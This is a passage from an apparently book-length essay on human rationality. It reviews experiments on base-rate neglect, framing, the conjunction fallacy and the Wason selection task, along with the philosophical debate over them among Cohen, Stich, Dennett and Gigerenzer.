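The answer is about 2 per cent, or lower if the test sometimes misses the disease. Only 18 per cent of the Harvard group said something close to 2 per cent, and 45 per cent said 95 per cent. Those who said 95 per cent presumably reasoned that a test with a 5 per cent error rate is right 95 per cent of the time. But the 5 per cent is the share of *healthy people* who test positive, not the share of *people who test positive* who are healthy. In practice, doctors mostly test patients who already have symptoms, and for them a positive result is much stronger evidence of disease. This may explain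 the mistake, but the question ruled out that situation.

### Six hundred lives

Tversky and Kahneman also studied choices. In an experiment published in 1981, they asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between plan A, which would save 200 people, and plan B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. A second group chose between plan C, under which 400 people would die, and plan D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Seventy-eight per cent chose D.

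A and C are the same plan, and so are B and D. Neither the certain plan nor the gamble is uniquely correct, because both save 200 people on average (1/3 × 600 for the gamble). A cautious person can prefer the certain plan and a bold person the gamble. But it is hard to defend a preference that reverses when only the wording changes.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and treat the two differently. Most people would rather have $800 for certain than an 85 per cent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. But most would rather risk an 85 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $800 for certain, although the gamble loses more on average. The disease plans look like gains when described by how many people are saved, and like losses when described by how many die. Kahneman and Tversky accepted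 that people may have their own attitudes to gains and losses, but here the same outcome counts as a gain or a loss depending on the wording.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

The chimpanzees at Ngamba Island tended to give up a box when the experimenter discredited the evidence for it. People do not always give up their beliefs when the evidence for them is discredited. In a 1975 experiment that Stich describes, Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people genuine and fake suicide notes and asked them to tell which were which. As the participants worked, the experimenters told some that they were doing much better than average, some that they were about average and some that they were doing much worse.

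The experimenters had decided on these scores in advance. Afterwards they told the participants this and showed each one the instruction sheet that had assigned him or her to success, failure or the average. The scores now meant nothing, so the three groups should have had much the same opinion of their own ability. But on a later questionnaire, the people who had "succeeded" still rated their performance and ability much higher than the average group did, and the people who had "failed" rated theirs lower. According to Stich, many variations on the experiment, some of them outside the laboratory, gave the same pattern.

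The comparison with the chimpanzees is a little unfair, because a belief about one's own talents is connected to more other beliefs than a belief about a box is. A participant who heard that she was good at the task may have thought of reasons why, such as all the novels she had read, and she still had those reasons after the score was withdrawn. If so, her mistake was forgetting that she had looked for them only because of the score.

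People are also overconfident in their knowledge. Samuels and Stich report that when people say they are 100 per cent certain of their answers to fairly hard questions, such as which of two cities is larger, they are typically right about 80 per cent of the time. Neither warnings nor rewards, which included champagne in some experiments, made a significant difference.

### How well the results have held up

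Psychologists have had trouble repeating many well-known experiments, but the framing effect has survived larger and more careful studies. In 2014 the Many Labs project reran a set of classic experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the disease-plan effect again, at roughly half its original size.

The Linda problem has a more complicated history. In 2001 Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig designed an experiment together because Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about what caused the error. Hertwig thought it was largely an ambiguity in the word "and". *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, reports a repeat of that experiment with 1,032 people, following a publicly registered plan. The effect appeared again with Linda, and the ambiguity explanation was not supported. But there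 was no effect with a second character, James, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed. This suggests that the error is real but depends on the story.

How often people make this error also depends on the circumstances. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin gave people the two-statement version of the Linda problem, which 85 per cent had got wrong in 1983. Significantly fewer got it wrong when there was a small payment for the right answer. The proportion fell dramatically when people could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three rather than two. Charness, Karni and Levin conclude that such errors may matter little in real economic decisions. That seems fair for decisions that people discuss and have money at stake in, but it is less reassuring about a doctor reading a test result alone.

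*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), the newest paper, tests the explanation as well as the effect. It reports three preregistered studies that compared Linda-style questions with a game of chance. In one round, a single player must draw a blue chip from a bag of 2 blue and 8 red, so the chance of winning is 0.2. Two other players form a team, and both must draw blue. One has the same mix of chips and the other has 8 blue and 2 red, so the team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In an earlier study by other researchers, 29 per cent of adults backed the team when the single player's chances were poor, and 9 per cent did so when they were good.

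Marshall and Meins found that adults who made this mistake in the game were also more likely to make the Linda mistake, which suggests a common cause. But asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people and not about chips, so the two mistakes can't have entirely the same cause. Both effects are smaller than the 1983 percentages might suggest, at least with plain numbers, and most adults get the game right.

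The results from children in these studies are the most relevant to whether the error is natural. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, children under ten answered the questions about people more or less at random, whether or not they were given a description of the person. By ten or eleven, a description misled them much as it misled adults. Marshall and Meins point out that people must learn what bank tellers and feminists are supposed to be like before they can judge by resemblance in this way. The younger children did not reason better, since their answers were at chance, but if Marshall and Meins are right, the adult form of the error is partly learned.

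Marshall and Meins cite recent work by others in which six-year-olds, like adults, tended to neglect base rates in favour of a description, even an irrelevant one. The selection task remains hard, although the result of 5 correct answers in 128 now looks extreme. Samuels and Stich put the success rate among college students at about 25 per cent on a version with letters and numbers.

### What the results imply about the rational animal

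Samuels and Stich distinguish three conclusions drawn from these experiments, each more pessimistic than the last. The mildest is that on many problems people's intuitive judgements regularly depart from the norms of good reasoning. The experiments support this well, if those norms are the Standard Picture's. The next is that many of these departures happen because people rely on heuristics such as representativeness. This is plausible for the Linda and engineers problems, though the chip game suggests that heuristics do not explain all the departures.

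The most pessimistic conclusion is that untutored people have no tools other than heuristics. Slovic and his colleagues came close to this view, as did the biologist Stephen Jay Gould when he wrote that our minds are "not built" to work by the rules of probability. But Kahneman and Tversky's own data count against it. Their participants used the base rate correctly when there was no description to distract them. In another study, 65 per cent of one group thought it more typical of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, but 83 per cent of another group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. People can evidently tell what is typical from what is common, at least sometimes.

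Kahneman writes that he often cringes when people credit him and Tversky with proving that human choices are irrational, because "irrational" is a strong word that suggests impulsiveness and a stubborn refusal to listen to argument. In his view they showed only that the "rational-agent model" of economics describes people badly. The model requires perfect consistency, which no finite mind can achieve, but it requires nothing else, so a perfectly rational agent could believe in ghosts as long as all her other beliefs were consistent with that one. Kahneman thinks that people are mostly reasonable but often need help to judge accurately. In his Nobel Prize essay, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, he presents the work as a study of the limits of human rationality.

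Kahneman objects partly to the word "irrational". He doesn't deny that the Harvard doctors were wrong, and a patient who is told "95 per cent" when the true figure is 2 per cent will not care much whether we call the mistake irrational or merely unreasonable. But he is right that a person can break a rule of probability without being impulsive or unwilling to listen to argument.

These results, like the Reagan answers, concern the evaluative sense of "rational". The participants' reactions support the claim that they are rational in the classifying sense. The students who preferred the argument from resemblance were choosing between reasons, though they chose the worse one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of 24 doctors their mistakes, most were surprised and dismayed, which requires some grasp of the rule they had broken. One student accepted the rule but not the criticism, saying,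 "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

Stich thinks that much of what the psychologists found would appal Aristotle, though some of it probably wouldn't, because Aristotle expected little of most people. He would find the errors of the decision scientists and the doctors harder to explain, because they had the teaching and long practice that he thought complete our reason. Locke, too, expected use and exercise to make people reasonable. But Kahneman and Tversky observed that a lifetime of examples does not teach most people even basic statistical principles, such as that small samples vary more than large ones. For example, average word length varies more from line to line than from page to page, but people who have read thousands of pages have never noticed, because they don't keep track of it.

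## Whether any experiment could show that people are irrational

In 1975 the psychologist Ward Edwards pointed out that nobody could drive a car without judging uncertainties fairly well, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen repeated the point at the start of *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). Cohen also found it odd that the students who do badly in experiments on reasoning go on to run the institutions of modern society. He thought psychologists now risked underestimating people's natural powers of reasoning.

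These remarks make it unlikely that people reason badly about everything. Cohen tried to prove the much stronger claim that no experiment could show a fault in normal people's competence. If he was right, the Linda problem and the four-card task can show that people make slips, but not that they reason from a wrong principle.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen built on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's account of good reasoning, which Stich (1988) quotes at length in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*. Goodman held that an inference is justified if it follows a valid rule, and that a rule is valid if it fits the inferences we actually make and accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we change the rule or reject the inference, whichever we are more willing to do. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but thought agreement between rules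 and inferences was all the justification either could have.

The rule "whatever regularly comes before an event causes it" implies that the cock's crow makes the sun rise, so we drop the rule. Someone who has made the Linda mistake may instead see which rule it breaks and take back the answer. This procedure revises rules and judgements until they fit each other. John Rawls later used it for moral principles and called its end point "reflective equilibrium". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make in suitable circumstances. Cohen started from intuitions, which he defined as "immediate and untutored" inclinations to judge.

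As Stich presents it, Cohen's argument has five steps:

1. The evidence for any theory of how people ought to reason consists of people's intuitions about particular inferences.
2. The theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that yields most of these intuitions. A few exceptions don't matter, just as physicists put up with gases that depart slightly from the ideal gas laws.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning starts from the same intuitions and idealises them in the same way.
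4. The two theories must therefore contain the same principles, so the competence of normal people matches the rules of good reasoning.
5. When people reason badly, the cause must lie in their performance, for example in poor attention or a short memory.

Cohen can therefore accept that people make any number of mistakes in reasoning, but not that their underlying competence is mistaken. The comparison with grammar makes this view tempting. Linguists could not discover that all English speakers have mastered the wrong grammar of English, because the grammar of English is whatever those speakers have mastered. Cohen's argument works if the rules of reasoning depend on reasoners as the rules of English depend on its speakers.

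In 1981, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed L. Jonathan Cohen's "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and Stich. Kahneman complained that Cohen left room for only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by the people in the experiments and unpardonable ones by psychologists.

### An overdue seven

In the dice game craps, a player throws two dice. Six of the 36 possible throws add up to seven, so the chance of a seven is 1/6 every time. Many gamblers believe that the chance rises with each throw that isn't a seven. This mistake, called the gambler's fallacy, is understandable. The chance of at least one seven in ten throws is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 per cent, so a player about to make ten throws is right to expect one. But if the first nine throws aren't sevens, the chance on the tenth is still 1/6.

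Cohen could explain the gambler's fallacy as follows. The gambler feels that a seven is due, but he would also agree that dice have no memory, and that a stranger who picked them up now would have the usual chance of throwing a seven. The simplest principles that keep most of his intuitions make each throw independent of the last, and leave out the feeling that a seven is due. For Cohen, these principles are both the correct rules and part of the gambler's own competence. The gambler has therefore mastered the right principle, but excitement or inattention kept him from applying it.

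This is plausible for many gamblers. But another gambler might hear the principle that sevens become due, think about it and his own bets, and endorse both. Stich and Nisbett, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, argued that plainly invalid rules do pass Goodman's test in this way. Old logic textbooks provide some evidence. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich quotes Henry Coppée's nineteenth-century *Elements of Logic*, which taught that if a face has not come up in very many throws, its chances "approach very near to certainty". Coppée was writing a textbook, so his mistake was presumably not due to excitement or inattention.

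On Cohen's premises, if Coppée's rule really belonged to people's competence, we would have to revise the theory of probability to fit. Cohen accepted this in general terms, writing that a different competence would be evidence for changing the norms. Brun (2009), in *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?*, describes the same choice in decision theory, where people's preferences regularly violate the norms and some theorists have concluded that the norms need revising. Revising the norms may be reasonable for preferences but not for dice, because a gambler who pays extra to bet on overdue sevens will lose money however many people share his intuitions.

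### Whose intuitions count?

Stich's main objection in 1985 was that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence in reasoning. Nobody assumes this about language, since an Alabama sharecropper, an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter have each mastered a somewhat different English. Cohen briefly suggested that competence in reasoning may be innate, but Stich replied that only evidence could show this.

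If competences differ, Cohen's method yields several sets of rules and no way to choose among them, and with reasoning, unlike dialects, we do need to choose. Stich considers two ways out:

- **Relativism:** each person's competence is right for that person. But then no rule could be too silly to be right for somebody who had mastered it. Stich says that if a stupid inference accords with someone's competence, the competence is stupid too.
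- **Majority rule:** the commonest competence is the right one. But there may be no majority, and a majority can be wrong. Most people ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A pupil who comes top in one test will often do a little worse in the next, because part of the first result was luck. Anyone who credits the drop to complacency has probably reasoned badly, with most of the population for company.

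Stich thought in 1985 that the experiments made large individual differences in competence "extremely plausible". This was too strong, because people who give different answers may differ only in attention or memory. By 1988 he described the evidence on how far ways of thinking are shared or cultural as fragmentary and very hard to interpret. But his objection to Cohen doesn't depend on the evidence, because Cohen claimed that competence cannot be faulty, and Stich needs only to show that it could be.

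A defender of reflective equilibrium could widen the test, so that rules of inference must also agree with a person's other beliefs. The gambler would then have to reconcile his rule with what he knows about how dice move, and most gamblers would fail. Stich answers that people with strange enough philosophical views could still make a strange rule fit their other beliefs. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium? (2024)* shows that philosophers are still working on which version of the method, if any, can be defended. But Cohen cannot adopt a wider version. His rules match ordinary competence only because both rest on untutored intuitions. If physics or teaching may correct those intuitions, the rules of good reasoning can go beyond what ordinary people have mastered.

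Cohen offered a different reply, which Stich quotes in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991). People may value different possible worlds, Cohen wrote, but there is "only one world to be known", so moral principles might reach several stable equilibria while principles of inference could not. Stich suspected that Cohen was on to something but didn't know what to make of it. Cohen's point does explain the error in thinking a seven is overdue, since the dice don't behave as Coppée said. But if the world determines which rules of inference are good, then intuitions are only evidence about them, and a whole population's intuitions could be wrong.

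Some philosophers accept this and call a rule rational if people who use it are likely to end up with true beliefs. Stich raises a problem for them too, by imagining a demon who starts feeding two people misleading evidence. One reasons as we do and comes to believe one falsehood after another. The other is deluded, and reasons so wildly that the misleading evidence happens to lead him to the truth. By their account the deluded man is now the rational one, which few people would accept.

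### Should experts decide?

Stich's own proposal in 1985, which he had developed with Nisbett, was that the intuitions of experts determine whether an inference is good. When we call someone's inference bad, we are comparing it with the rules that experts in that kind of reasoning accept after reflection. Most educated people find regression to the mean odd at first, but sensible ones come to distrust their intuition when they learn that statisticians accept the principle. On this view, there is no paradox in psychologists testing ordinary people against expert standards. Stich says defective lay reasoning should surprise us no more than defective lay physics.

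This largely concedes that right reasoning is learned, and Stich welcomes the concession. He compares competence in reasoning to an accent. Education and practice might improve a faulty competence, just as a child from Liverpool can learn to speak like an Oxford don, whereas an innate one could not be improved. "Expert" here has to mean someone with trained intuitions, since even doctoral students in decision science got the Linda problem wrong.

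But someone had to discover the rules before experts could be taught them. Francis Galton worked out regression to the mean in the nineteenth century without being taught it, and people who find it odd can usually follow the explanation. So on the expert view people learn the rules, but learning them requires an ability to recognise a better argument, and it is hard to see how lessons could create that ability from nothing.

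In his reply to Stich, Cohen wrote that everyone in the controversy believes that he or she can, in principle, teach anyone else the correct rules. Stich called this plainly false, citing severely ill mental patients and senile people. These are weak counterexamples, because Cohen's argument concerned normal people. A better objection is that being able to learn a rule, as a newborn can learn English, is different from having mastered it. If ordinary people can learn probability theory, they have a natural capacity for it, as Aristotle and Locke would have agreed, but this doesn't show that they already know its principles.

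By 1988 Stich had given up the expert proposal. He argued that a community of experts could accept absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs, and that counting only those who reason well as experts would make the proposal circular. He also doubted that analysing our word "justified" could tell anyone how to think, since another culture might have a different word and be just as attached to it. He preferred to ask which ways of thinking lead to things that people value, such as happiness.

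### Could an irrational creature have beliefs?

Stich also examines two arguments he finds in the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, though he allows that Dennett may only have entertained them. The first draws on Dennett's view that when we say somebody believes something, we treat that person as an "intentional system", which has the beliefs it ought to have given its senses, needs and history, wants what it ought to want, and acts accordingly. If a man says both that his keys are in his bag and that they aren't, we assume that he misspoke or that we misheard, rather than that he believes both.

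Dennett's view implies that whoever has beliefs is rational. If he is right, nobody could find people who systematically infer irrationally, because inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones, and a creature too irrational to have beliefs can't infer anything. But his view doesn't guarantee that people are rational, since they might not have beliefs.

Stich replies that we describe people with inconsistent beliefs all the time. Many of the students in the four-card experiment vigorously defended the wrong cards, and nothing suggests that they had misunderstood the question. He explains the example of the keys differently. When we ascribe beliefs to people, we assume that they are like us in relevant ways. We can easily describe the students' mistake because we can imagine making it, but we can't imagine sincerely believing a flat contradiction about our keys.

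Stich's account fits ordinary practice better, because we easily ascribe mistakes to people every day. It also changes what the argument can prove, because if understanding others depends on their similarity to us, a creature that reasoned far better than we do might be as hard to understand as one that reasoned far worse.

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, agreed that we can interpret only people whose beliefs are largely like ours, and tried to show that most of those beliefs must be true. He asked us to imagine an interpreter who knows everything and has only true beliefs. To understand us, this interpreter would have to share most of our beliefs, so most of them would have to be true. Stich points out that such an interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were already true, which is what Davidson was trying to prove.

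### Natural selection and true beliefs

Dennett's second argument, as Stich reconstructs it, is that natural selection favours ways of inferring that generally yield true beliefs, since animals with true beliefs cope better. Such ways of inferring are rational, so human beings, as products of millions of years of selection, must infer rationally. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that selection guarantees that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous".

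Stich attacks the first premise with experiments on rats by John Garcia and his colleagues. They gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours later. The rats did not come to avoid the cage or pellets of a particular size. When they had eaten two things before falling ill, they mostly avoided the less familiar one rather than the one they had eaten last.

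The rats behave as if they believed that the food had made them ill. In the laboratory this belief is false, and Stich suspects that it is usually false in the wild too, where infections presumably cause much illness unrelated to food. Selection could still favour the habit. Suppose a rat falls ill ten times, and food is the cause three times. If avoiding a harmless food does the rat 1 unit of harm and eating a poison again does 100, always blaming the food is wrong seven times out of ten but does only 7 × 1 = 7 units of harm, while never blaming it does 3 × 100 = 300.

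A rat that accurately puts the risk of poisoning at 30 per cent can rationally avoid the food without believing that it is poisonous, as a defender of the argument could point out. But the premise still fails, because selection wouldn't favour that rat over one that is convinced the food is poisonous, as long as both avoid it.

Stich argues that the second premise fails when an animal uses a reliable method outside the setting that shaped it. One species of toad learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but will keep swallowing air-gun pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Stich grants that it is hard to say what would be rational for a toad, so he turns to people. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl droppings and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a bush monkey. Nisbett and his fellow psychologist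 Lee Ross suggested that the droppings look like ringworm and that the monkey's jerky movements look like a seizure. They thought people in industrial societies also rely on resemblance when guessing the causes of disease or crime. Expecting causes to resemble their effects may have served our ancestors well enough, but that doesn't make it a good way to find the cause of cancer.

Defining "rational" as "favoured by selection" would make it true by definition that people are rational, but it would not answer the psychologists' findings, since they were testing people against logic and probability theory. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, similarly warn that good evolutionary reasons for having a rule of thumb do not show that people reason well with it. Evolution is still a good place to look for an explanation of what people do well. Papineau, in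 *The Evolution of Knowledge*, takes it as given that human beings far surpass other animals at forming accurate beliefs on a wide range of topics, and sets out to explain how we came to be so good at it, given our evolutionary history.

### Wholesale and local error

According to another argument, which needs no theory of intuition, belief or evolution, the claim that human beings are irrational undermines itself. If the claim is true, we shouldn't trust the conclusions of human reasoning. But only human reasoning could lead us to the claim, so we should never accept it. Stein (1997), in *Can We Be Justified in Believing that Humans are Irrational?*, rejects this argument. It may have some force against someone who says that all human reasoning is worthless, but it has none against someone who says that we make particular kinds of error. We know that our eyes misjudge certain lines because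 we can measure them with a ruler. Psychologists who feel that the feminist bank teller is the more probable answer can likewise count cases and find that the feeling is wrong.

Philosophers can therefore establish something about human rationality without experiments, though much less than Cohen hoped. If a creature's supposed opinions bore no relation to what it saw, wanted or had just concluded, we would have no grounds for saying that it had opinions. So it is probably incoherent to describe anybody as irrational through and through. But people could mostly draw sensible conclusions and still misjudge conjunctions, base rates and runs of dice in a predictable direction. Cohen's and Dennett's arguments don't rule this out.

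Stein's *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) had already rejected Cohen's argument, and Taylor's *Cohen on cognitive competence* (1987) had reversed Cohen's title to ask whether philosophy can demonstrate that people are rational. Hume would have said it can't. In 1739 he called reason a kind of cause "of which truth is the natural effect", but said that other causes often interrupt it. As *Humans*, a Times Higher Education review of Stein's book, points out, Hume thought we learn this about ourselves from experience and not by reflecting on logic.

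People who agree about the errors can still disagree about whether to call them irrational. The psychologist Jonathan Evans has argued that a wrong answer in a reasoning experiment no more deserves the word "irrational" than a mistake in any other mental ability. Guenther and Olson (2014) reply that the word is appropriate. It does seem natural for errors of reasoning, since we can ask people to justify a conclusion but don't expect them to justify forgetting a telephone number.

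Psychologists still have to show, for each supposed error, that it is one. Sosa and Galloway (2000), in *Man the rational animal?*, argue that close attention to the exact content of the well-known results casts doubt on the philosophical conclusions some have drawn from them. Stich concedes that people may misunderstand a question or use premises the experimenter never thought of, and that any particular supposed defect of competence may turn out to be something else. He credits Cohen with keeping the field honest for most of two decades by proposing such explanations.

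## Whether people reason well under the right conditions

In 1972 Philip Johnson-Laird, Paolo Legrenzi and Maria Legrenzi gave participants in Britain a version of Wason's four-card task in which they imagined sorting letters at a post office. The rule was "If a letter is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d meant five old pence). Two of the four envelopes lay face down, one sealed and one unsealed, and two lay face up, one with a 5d stamp and one with a 4d stamp. Participants had to say which envelopes to turn over to find out whether anyone had broken the rule. The right choices are the sealed envelope, which may have too little postage, and the one with the 4d stamp, which may be sealed. Twenty-two of the 24 participants got this right, although hardly anyone solves the abstract version.

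When people solve a problem in one form but fail it in another, the failure is hard to blame simply on a lack of ability. Some psychologists conclude that the famous reasoning tests mislead the people who take them. Gigerenzer and his allies add that the tests are scored by the wrong standards. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reason evolved for arguing with other people, and that testing people alone therefore shows it at its worst.

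### Checking rules and testing claims

The envelope result at first seemed to show that people reason well about familiar things. In Britain at the time, unsealed mail was cheaper to send. When Richard Griggs and James Cox tried the postage rule on Americans in 1982, they couldn't reproduce the result, *Psychology Classics* (2012) reports. Their participants did much better with a rule they knew. Asked to imagine being a police officer checking that anyone drinking beer in a bar was over 19, 75 per cent chose correctly, according to Nautilus.

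Familiarity was only part of the explanation. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, point out that some concrete, familiar rules gave poor results, while some abstract or unfamiliar ones gave good results. The successful rules mostly said what people must or may do. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and found the correct choice in 19 per cent of answers to abstract rules, 29 per cent for everyday rules and 64 per cent for rules of duty or permission. These figures count only the four most common patterns of choice, so they overstate success a little. People do better with rules of duty or permission, but 22 out of 24 is far above the average.

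A rule of duty also changes the question. The postal worker assumes the rule is in force and looks for people who break it, while the participant in the abstract version has to find out whether the rule is true. Sperber and colleagues therefore doubt that we can learn much about the second kind of problem from people's success with the first.

Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug tested people on the rule that anyone who works at the weekend gets a weekday off. Of the participants who imagined being the employee, 75 per cent checked the people who had worked at the weekend and the people who had got no day off, which is the logically correct choice. Those who imagined being the employer mostly checked the people who had *not* worked and the people who *had* got a day off, a pair that only 2 per cent of the "employees" chose. Each group was looking for people who might be cheating it, and only the employees'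 search happened to agree with logic. So people seem to be good at catching cheats, but this useful skill isn't the tacit mastery of logic that some defenders of human rationality hoped to find.

Even the usual answer to the abstract version makes some sense as a way to test a claim. Suppose the rule is "If there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other," and the cards show A, G, 7 and 8. Only the A and the 8 could break the rule. Suppose each has an even chance of doing so, independently of the other. Someone who turns over only the A, and calls the rule true if there is a 7 on the back, is wrong only when the A fits the rule and the 8 breaks it. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so this person is right three times in four. Outside the laboratory the odds are often better. To find out whether all ravens are black, it is far more efficient to check ravens than to check everything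 that isn't black.

This defends people who turn over only the A. It is a weaker defense of the students who saw a second card break the rule and still insisted that they had needed only one card.

### What people hear in the question

Participants interpret the experimenter's words as they would in ordinary conversation. Listeners take "some of the marbles are small" to mean "some but not all", because a speaker would normally say "all" if all of them were small. In logic, however, "some" is compatible with "all". Politzer (2004), in *Rationality and the experimental study of reasoning*, argues that many supposed errors are sound inferences from what people reasonably took the words to mean.

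A mother tells her son, "If you mow the lawn, you can have five pounds." He doesn't mow it, and concludes that he won't get the money. Logicians call this a fallacy, because her promise doesn't cover what happens if he doesn't mow the lawn, but the boy has correctly taken her to mean "only if". Politzer reports that the rate of such fallacies falls by half when experimenters rule out that reading. He doesn't explain every error this way. Given "If there is a D, there is a G" and "There is no G", about a third of people fail to infer that there is no D, which he treats as a genuine limit, probably one of short-term memory.

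The Linda problem can be interpreted similarly. People who see "bank teller" listed beside "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the first option to mean "bank teller and *not* active in the feminist movement". They can then rank the feminist bank teller as more likely without breaking any rule of probability. Politzer estimates that only about a quarter of people actually commit the conjunction fallacy.

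That estimate looks low. More than half of Tversky and Kahneman's participants still made the error when the wording ruled out this reading, and nearly all the doctors had understood their question as intended. The way people interpret questions in conversation probably explains a good part of the effect, but at least a large minority do make the mistake the experimenters described.

### Counting people instead of weighing chances

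Gigerenzer thinks the word "probable" is a problem because in ordinary use it can mean "plausible" or "well supported by evidence", especially when it applies to a single person. He would instead ask how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. In some experiments this change cut the error rate from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) adds that it explains why Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget found that twelve-year-olds understand that a part can't be larger than the whole, when most adults seemed to miss this in the Linda problem. Inhelder and Piaget had asked the children about numbers of things.

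The improvement is less dependable than those figures suggest. Kahneman, Mellers and Hertwig asked for numbers of people in their joint experiment, and the repeat with 1,032 participants did the same. Both studies still found the error in the Linda problem. Asking for numbers often helps people see that one group lies inside the other, but not always.

The evidence is stronger for problems like the Harvard one, where a test for a rare disease comes back positive. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reworded that problem to use numbers of people out of every 1,000, 76 per cent of their participants answered correctly, compared with 12 per cent for the original wording.

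Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, use a problem about breast cancer screening that David Eddy had put to doctors. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. If a woman has cancer, the chance of a positive result is 90 per cent, and if she doesn't, it is 10 per cent. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is then

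(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.08.

Ninety-five of Eddy's 100 doctors gave answers averaging about 75 per cent. The same facts in numbers are that, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of these test positive, while 99 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. The sum is now

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 0.08.

The first calculation needs three multiplications that the second doesn't, because the counts 9 and 99 already reflect how rare the disease is. A rate of 90 per cent would be the same whether ten women had cancer or ten thousand, so anyone who starts from percentages has to account for the rarity separately. Hertwig and Ortmann call counts like 9 and 99 *natural frequencies*.

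In a study by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers across 15 problems from about one in six to one in two. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes an experiment in which 27 judges, law professors and other professional jurists read files on rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. Only 13 per cent could work out from percentages how likely it was that the defendant had left the traces, while 68 per cent could do so from natural frequencies. The wording also affected their verdicts, with 45 per cent willing to convict after reading the percentages and 32 per cent after reading the frequencies.

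Other researchers have found the same effect, usually from a lower starting point. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled dozens of studies and found an average success rate of about 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people still got the wrong answer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that minds evolved to handle counts, since our ancestors met events one at a time and percentages became common only after the French Revolution. But counts also make the arithmetic easier, which would predict much the same results, and psychologists still dispute why people reason better with counts than with percentages. The evolutionary explanation would support the claim that people are natural statisticians, while the arithmetical one shows only that people do better on easier sums.

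### Trick questions

The questions experimenters choose can also make people look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a woman knows only one thing about Australian cities, that Canberra is the capital, and so guesses that it is larger than any other city. Among the 20 largest Australian cities, Hertwig and Ortmann calculate, this guess is right in 74 per cent of the pairs that include Canberra. If she says she is 75 per cent sure, her confidence matches her accuracy almost exactly. But an experimenter who asks her only to compare Canberra with Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth or Adelaide will find her wrong every time and conclude that she is greatly overconfident.

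Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested whether overconfidence depends on how questions are chosen. When asked about pairs drawn at random from the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 residents, participants answered 71.7 per cent correctly and reported an average confidence of 70.8 per cent. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they answered 52.9 per cent correctly and reported an average confidence of 66.7 per cent. A later review of 130 sets of data also found large overconfidence for selected questions and almost none for random ones. This is probably the clearest support for the view that the tests mislead, because participants did nothing differently on the two sets of questions.

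The engineers and lawyers problem had a related fault. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the descriptions were drawn at random from a pool, but they had written the descriptions themselves. When Gigerenzer's group let people draw descriptions from a real urn, the neglect of base rates largely disappeared. People have good reason to ignore a base rate if they suspect that someone picked the case on purpose, but the original answers remain hard to defend if the participants believed what the experimenter told them.

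### Judging a way of thinking by its results

Even when the questions are fair, we need a standard for judging people's answers. Gigerenzer's alternative to the Standard Picture, ecological rationality, builds on the work of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind and its limits as one blade and the environment it works in as the other. We can't tell how well scissors cut by looking at one blade, so ecological rationality judges the mind and its environment together.

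One of Gigerenzer's examples is the take-the-best heuristic. To choose between two things, a person goes through clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that distinguishes them. Suppose we want to know which of two cities is larger, and our clues, from most to least reliable, are whether a city is the national capital, has a top-division football team, is on an express railway line and has a university. Neither city is the capital. City A has a football team and City B doesn't, so we pick A without considering that B has the railway line and the university.

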